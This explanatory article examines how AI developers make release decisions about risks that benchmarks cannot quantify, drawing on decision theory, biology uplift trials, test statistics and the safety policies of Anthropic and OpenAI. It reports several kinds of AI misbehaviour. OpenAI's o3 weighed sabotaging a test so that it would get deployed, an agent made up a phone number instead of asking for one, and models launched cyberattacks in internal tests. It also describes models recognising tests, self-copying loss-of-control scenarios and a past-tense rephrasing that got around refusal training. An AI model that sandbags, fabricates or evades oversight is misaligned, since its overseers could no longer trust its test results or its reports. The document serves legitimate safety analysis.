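# How to Make AI Safety and Release Decisions About Risks That No Benchmark Can Quantify

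## What is a risk that no benchmark can quantify?

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. The same model can write software, answer a question about virology and fill in a web form. Developers test each new model before releasing it, and the results help them decide whether to release it, who gets access and what safeguards to use. But some of the most serious dangers have no test whose score rises as the danger rises, and developers and governments still have to make decisions about them.

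### From a score to a release decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored with a number, that anyone can use to compare models. Many benchmarks test useful skills such as mathematics or software engineering. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. It may be a benchmark. Testers may also search more freely for weaknesses, adapting their methods to the model. This is called red-teaming.

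Several leading developers set capability thresholds to turn results into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer that will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

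In principle, the developer works out how a model might contribute to some harm, chooses tests for the abilities involved, runs them and compares the results with the threshold. If the model falls clearly short, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If it reaches the threshold, it needs stronger protections, and the developer then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Some developers present this assessment in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluation regime consists of the tests, the rules, the reviewers and the people who make the final decision.

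Test results do not always make clear whether a model has passed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had passed one, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Even a clear test result is only a proxy for a risk that nobody can measure directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm. A test score measures neither, since it is typically the share of tasks that a model completed under particular conditions. To estimate the risk from a model that scored 60%, a developer would also need to know how many people would try to misuse it, what else they would need, who might stop them, and how much damage they would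 do if they succeeded. The paper also separates analysing a risk from judging whether it is acceptable, so a developer who knew the exact size of a risk would still have to decide whether to take it.

### Known odds and missing odds

Economists have argued about this sort of ignorance for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits, and thought the answer lay in a confusion over the word "risk". He began with cases where the odds are available. We can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer has to estimate the chance of a fire from how many buildings burned in past years, and can then spread the loss over many owners. A champagne maker loses a fairly constant proportion of bottles to bursting, and so treats the breakage as a cost of production, like wages.

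A manufacturer deciding whether to make a large extension to a factory can do some calculations, but the decision depends on a combination of circumstances that has no close match. The manufacturer has no set of similar extensions in similar markets from which to calculate a failure rate. Knight used "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. A case is measurable if someone can assemble a group of comparable instances.

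Knight accepted that people facing uncertainty still have numbers in mind. A manufacturer forms an estimate and some sense of how far to trust it, and the result can look just like a probability. Knight thought it misleading to treat this as an objective probability, but he conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone dealing with a single case on its own merits, who must act on the best figure available. That concession is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss made-up odds altogether, and much of the dispute over how to handle AI's unmeasured dangers is about how far to rely on such estimates.

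People who write about AI mostly ignore Knight's vocabulary and say "risk" for both situations. A more recent term covers the harder one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, were looking for ways to choose policies whose effects would run for decades. They described deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

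- the models that describe how the main forces at work produce outcomes;
- the probabilities to put on the important variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes against one another.

This definition is broader than Knight's idea. It covers cases where two experts each feel sure of the odds, but one says 1 in 10 and the other says 1 in 100,000, so the people who must act have no agreed probability to use. It also covers cases where nobody can say how an AI system might cause a disaster, so there is no agreed event to assign a probability to. And it covers disagreements about values, since two people who share every forecast may still disagree about how much medical progress is worth a small chance of catastrophe.

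### Why the number is missing

Loss of control is the clearest example of a danger with no past cases. In these scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to getting control back. For example, a developer might give a system wide access to cloud computing, and the system might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down everywhere. An insurer can estimate the risk of building fires from years of records, but there are no cases of loss of control to count. Their absence over a few years is weak evidence about the next few, because the technology has changed so much in that time. Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, which makes this close to a textbook case of deep uncertainty. Some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others consider even human extinction a plausible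 outcome. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

Other harms arise from how a society uses AI, so a test of one model cannot find them. Erosion of trust is one example. A single subtle mistake in a chatbot's news summary matters very little, and the chatbot may well pass all of its developer's accuracy tests. But if a great many readers are exposed to the same small rate of error over several years, they may come to doubt sound information along with the bad. The loss depends on how many people use such tools, what they have stopped reading, and how newspapers and governments respond. Concentration of power is another example. A government could use AI to analyse vast streams of data and serve its citizens better, or use the same ability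 for surveillance and social control, and the model's test score would be the same in either case. Bengio and colleagues note that disruptions to individual autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they set off wider effects. They call this possibility highly speculative and say that methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking.

Testers also have no assurance that a frontier model behaves the same way during a test as it would otherwise. In one experiment, testers gave OpenAI's model o3 questions from a dangerous-capability evaluation and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of that capability. In its intermediate reasoning, o3 guessed that the task was a test and then wrote, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. It makes low scores much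 less reliable than high ones, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. If a model fails, it may lack the ability or may have it and not have used it that time, and the tester cannot determine which from the score alone.

Some dangers can't be quantified because nobody has thought of them yet. People can only write tests for dangers they have in mind, and the only examples available are ones that have since come to light. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers discovered that merely putting a request in the past tense could get around the training. Tests written before that discovery would have had no reason to include it. Nobody knows how many such surprises are still to come. Knight allowed for something similar when he described events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they can hardly be called errors of judgement.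 Lempert and colleagues make the related point that the forces that dominate the long-term future may be very unlike today's and hard to imagine from present experience.

A single risk can be hard to quantify for several of these reasons at once. Loss of control, for example, has no past cases, and the systems that might cause it are also the most likely to recognise a test. It still helps to separate the reasons, because they need different responses. Nobody would want to wait for catastrophes to happen in order to collect data on them. When models recognise tests, testers may be able to disguise the tests better. Researchers can study effects on trust by collecting years of survey data, but the results may arrive long after the release decision.

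### A matter of degree

By contrast, a benchmark can measure some hacking skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This percentage can be calculated because there is a list of flaws to count against and each answer is right or wrong. The organisers can also repeat the exercise next year with a new model, and if the percentage rises, the ability has very probably risen too.

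A model's score on finding software flaws does not measure the risk of releasing it. Finding a flaw can help a company repair it or a criminal exploit it, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. To estimate the harm from release, an analyst would need to know how fast defenders install repairs, how many attackers lack the skill today, and what they would target. Cyberattacks are common, so the analyst can at least look for records that would help answer these questions.

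The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon is harder to measure. Testers can score the model's knowledge of pathogens and the quality of its laboratory instructions, but they cannot responsibly have a novice build the weapon to see whether the instructions work. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would hinder someone who had good advice. Testers have to rely on expert opinion for both questions.

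Loss of control is harder to quantify, though some of the abilities it would require can be measured. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published scores for two models on tasks that a system would need to complete to copy itself and keep running. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were mixed. Scores like these can show an ability growing from one model to the next, but no one has tested how they relate to an actual loss of control. Nobody knows which combination of abilities would be enough, or how often a system that had them would use them against its operators. If no one has imagined a danger, no one can design a test for even part of it.

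Knight wrote of "all gradations" between a group of near-identical cases and a wholly unique judgement, and doubted that either extreme ever occurs in practice. The claim that no benchmark can quantify a risk is therefore about how far the best available score is from measuring the harm. Better tests can narrow that gap, but even a benchmark that tracks one ability perfectly may leave most of it.

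### Two ways to decide without the score

A developer with a finished model cannot postpone the decision until measurements improve, because holding the model back is also a decision, and it deprives people of the model's benefits. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

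One approach is to estimate the missing number by judgement. Analysts use experts, models and any available records to estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. They then apply an expected-value threshold, which accepts an option if the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm is below a set limit or below the benefit. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion loss counts as $5 million. If the chance is really 1 in 100, it counts as $500 million, so the result depends heavily on the estimate.

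The other family of methods comes from planning for climate change, water supply and defence, where forecasts have often failed. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes one of them, Robust Decision Making. Planners test their options against many plausible futures instead of starting from a best estimate. They look for a robust option, meaning one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of those futures, even if it is not the best in any. Often they choose a plan that changes as new information comes in. The parties have to agree on which futures to include, but they can begin without agreeing on the odds.

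## Why do tests leave some AI risks unsettled?

By early 2026, AI developers' models passed most of the available tests of skills relevant to biological weapons, but nobody could say how much this increased the danger.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them still get questions wrong. The newsletter Understanding AI traced the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects. When it came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores can't rise much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores get this close to the limit. The usual response is to write a harder one, but *Open-World Evaluations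 for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the replacements from the past two years are already approaching saturation.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers had been relying on low scores. If a model knew less virology than a virologist, that was some reason to think it would not help an amateur much. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Developers could no longer point to a low score, but the high score did not show that the model would help an amateur much, because a written exam does not cover materials, equipment or hands-on skill.

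In a post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. The company could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but passing those tests was not a strong argument that risks were high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, and this ambiguity contributed to a rewrite of the policy. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company has a weak case to present to them if it isn't sure its model has crossed the threshold.

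### Knowledge and laboratory skill

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts. They recruited 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds for the written questions and 47 with scientific training and programming experience for the coding tasks. Several of the tasks came from benchmarks on which frontier models already do well, so novices may have needed to do little more than pass on the model's answers.

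Anthropic had looked for evidence closer to the real danger. In its post, it mentions supporting an extensive "wet-lab" trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals, but does not name the trial. It was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, six days before the post. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

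The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous content. Nobody taught either group how to do the work or told them which materials to use. Three of the five tasks made up the core of a method for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

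Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though a gap of that size could be chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

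Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it are weak evidence that AI did not help. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

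The trial did change some minds. METR's post, by a member of the trial team, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions about it, and that several then lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also established how often beginners succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' forecasts of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Some of this narrowing may have come from reading the other forecasts.

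Even a much larger trial would have measured success at laboratory tasks, which is several steps away from an attack. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use quantitative risk models to link what they can measure to the harm that might follow, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that those methods suit systems whose possible failures people can list in advance.

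### Studies that finish too late

The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. METR reports that developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory sessions. The researchers gave the AI group access to new models from the three companies as they appeared, so the help changed partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived with four days left. The paper came out six months after the last session. Anthropic gave this delay as a main reason its evidence remained ambiguous, because more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete.

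METR proposes running trials of this kind about twice a year to check what the quick tests mean. Between trials, a developer could test each new model with benchmarks. This only works if the developer can correct a mistake. After a bad result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. METR adds that the plan also fails if too much harm could happen before the next trial. Quicker trials would help, but people would still need time to learn a skill and use it.

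### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's o3 considered failing a test on purpose after testers told it what a high score might lead to. Kapoor and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly recognise tests without such a hint, and may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo have all documented it.

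A model's awareness that it is being tested matters more when the test measures its tendencies than when it measures its abilities. Success at a task still proves an ability, even if the model knew that someone was checking. But if an agent behaves well because it has noticed the tester, the tester learns little about whether it will deceive its users.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that disguising tests is becoming impractical with capable models. When they set an agent the task of publishing an app, they told it that it was in an evaluation. They publish their methods, so a future agent might come across a description of the test while working on something else. Telling the agent had drawbacks too. They said they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect that their instructions encouraged it to make up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

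### How much a clean record proves

A developer can have a test that is hard enough, close to real use and undetectable to the model, and still learn less from a perfect result than it might seem. Suppose the developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never does the forbidden thing. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to set an upper limit, at 95% confidence, is to find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

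(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is therefore 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. The real rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. If users made 10 million comparable requests a day, a rate at the limit would produce about 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. If the model fails once during testing, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

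Even those numbers are valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs are 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and each prompt either always triggers the failure or never does. The developer then has 100 independent pieces of evidence and a limit of about 3%.

Test runs also have to resemble real use. If one real request in 1,000 is of an especially risky kind, a representative sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them. Ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on those requests. People who want the model to misbehave will also keep rewording their requests until something works, rather than choosing them at random. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 3,300 chance of working, someone who made about 2,300 attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

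Strategic behaviour weakens the calculation more. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 1 in 330. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can limit how often it might fail elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If graders miss half of them, the limit doubles. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented phone number only when they reviewed the agent's records, and Apple approved the app with the number in it.

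### The dispute over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on a list of questions. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

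Developers can measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The Chinese news report *OpenAI Publishes Internal Perplexity Data* (Yang, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

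Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *OpenAI Proposes a Speed Limit Sign for AI* (Ifeng Technology, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

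Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

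OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on the first point. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the perplexity figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the proposal's problems. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, a loss of 1.00 per token for the first corresponds to 0.77 for the second.

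It is harder to judge whether a company is gaming a test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen et al. expect subtler ones, and some changes to training would leave it unclear whether a company was cheating. They still support the proposal, arguing that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, and that companies could amend the standard as problems came to light.

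Perplexity has a clear advantage over the biology exams because it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But it is even less closely tied to any particular harm than the exams are. A developer who knows a model's perplexity to three decimal places does not know whether the model can help with a pathogen, let alone whether anyone will use it that way. Kaplan wants developers to track other measures too, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the harms people fear, but they are still proxies for them.

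### What better tests can reach

Much of the trouble described so far comes from flaws in the tests that researchers can fix. Ordinary benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train an agent for any task precise enough to score automatically. They can also understate it, when an agent that could have done the job gets stuck on a login page. Kapoor and colleagues recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent gets a long, untidy task in the real world. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts then read through the record of what it did.

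In the first of these evaluations, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The other time, the agent had lost track of some login details, which it could have handled itself. The app had faults, including a sound switch that did nothing, but this was still good evidence that agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

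The method addresses some complaints about benchmarks. It is hard to saturate, since testers can always choose a harder task, and the result is much closer to something people care about. It can also give early warning, because an ability that an agent shows once under favourable conditions may soon be common.

This kind of evaluation is far less useful for showing that something rarely happens. By the earlier calculation, one clean run is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The App Store run cost about $1,000, mostly for checking whether Apple had replied, and 3 million runs at that price would cost $3 billion. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations are hard to repeat exactly and cannot reliably rank models. Reviewers may also miss things, because the record of a single long task can be hundreds of millions of tokens long.

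For the most serious risks, a realistic test can be dangerous. The researchers could let an agent publish a breathing app because little could go wrong, but they still kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine, checked on it every day and relied on a human to approve the final release. A fully realistic test of whether an agent would escape its operators' control would require removing those precautions.

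## How are AI release decisions made when tests are inconclusive?

Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for handling new models that mix three kinds of reasoning. A threshold rule calls for stronger safeguards once a model shows a given ability. A precautionary rule calls for them unless the company can show that the model lacks the ability. A company may also weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of going ahead. When test results are unclear, a strict threshold rule leaves the safeguards as they are, a precautionary rule strengthens them, and weighing could lead to either decision.

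### Acting on doubt

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for models that reached a matching threshold of ability. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, from May 2025, still committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable.

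In October 2024, Anthropic changed how it handled unclear test results. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Its reasons, recorded in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), were that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or may be too cautious.

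When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also tightened security to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to run a copy.

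Precaution was fairly easy to justify here because the safeguards were affordable. They might have prevented an attack if Opus 4 was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, and if it wasn't, the company had spent money unnecessarily and blocked some harmless questions. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but that this might not be possible at higher levels. The same reasoning is much harder to act on when the only adequate precaution is to hold back the model.

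Anthropic used a milder form of precaution in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to describe the risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway.

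A safeguard applied as a precaution can still fail to work in some places. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

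Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic thought the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February estimate had not considered these platforms, although the filters themselves may have been as good as Anthropic believed.

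### From fixed levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced most of this system in February 2026, partly because test results were ambiguous. Another reason was that when it came to define the levels above ASL-3, which it had left largely undefined, it doubted that any company could meet them alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

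Anthropic's new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, for instance, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its AI development more closely and publish what it finds. Anthropic follows the industry recommendations where it can, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

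Anthropic's main tool for these decisions is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the company's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. For each danger, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, then explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no maximum acceptable risk and gives no formula for comparing risks with benefits.

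Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, only after deciding.

Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what rival systems already pose. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, and Anthropic judges that the industry's systems together pose a high risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

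Extra scrutiny makes sense because every developer can use the marginal argument at once. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and any one of them would be enough for an attacker. Removing one model would leave the attacker with four others, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, however large the total risk is. But a company that ignored its rivals might lose influence over the industry without making anyone safer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

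Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It can also pause in other situations but has not promised to.

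### A verdict on misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses at length the danger of misalignment, for which there is no decisive test. A misaligned model acts on aims that its developers would object to. For example, a model that Anthropic's staff rely on for research might poison the training data of later models or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

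The report breaks the risk into parts. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's detailed commentary, sets out the structure. Misalignment may be known or unknown. If it is unknown, it may be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, or it may appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

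If a type of misalignment had a 1% chance of occurring and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm would be a thousandth of the full amount. Anthropic stated its main claims in words, without the numbers this calculation requires. It judged that its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a hidden aim without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. It considered severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it had trained models to be misaligned, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It was less confident about misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, but still called the expected harm low and thought safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm.

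Together these claims implied a "very low" risk, the same rating as in February, but Anthropic rated it "low", one step higher, to allow for increased uncertainty after recent incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review the draft. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company" and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported.

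Thezvi accepts the equation as true by definition but does not see how anyone could measure its terms. The terms also depend on one another. A model that is good at hiding its aims is more likely to be misaligned without anyone noticing, and harder to stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, it has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and safeguards would miss 90% of the harm. If it doesn't, those figures are 1% and 10%. The expected harm is then about 1% of what a misaligned model would do without safeguards. Multiplying the weighted average of the two probabilities by that of the two failure rates would give about 0.34%, roughly a third of the right answer. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about covert capabilities.

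Past failures also cast doubt on the claims about monitoring. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Despite these objections, thezvi agrees that "low" was a reasonable rating for the models of the time.

Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks it had identified, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That conclusion depends partly on how much one values benefits such as having a cautious company among the leading developers.

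### When a risk has to be measurable

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved its strictest treatment for risks that could be measured. OpenAI would track a category of risk only if it met five conditions. AI had to have a plausible way to cause the harm. The harm had to be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger had to be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI had to be able to create or adopt tests of abilities that correspond closely to the potential for the harm.

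Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the conditions. For each, OpenAI defined a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold. A model that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The company's leaders made the decisions, and a board committee oversaw the process.

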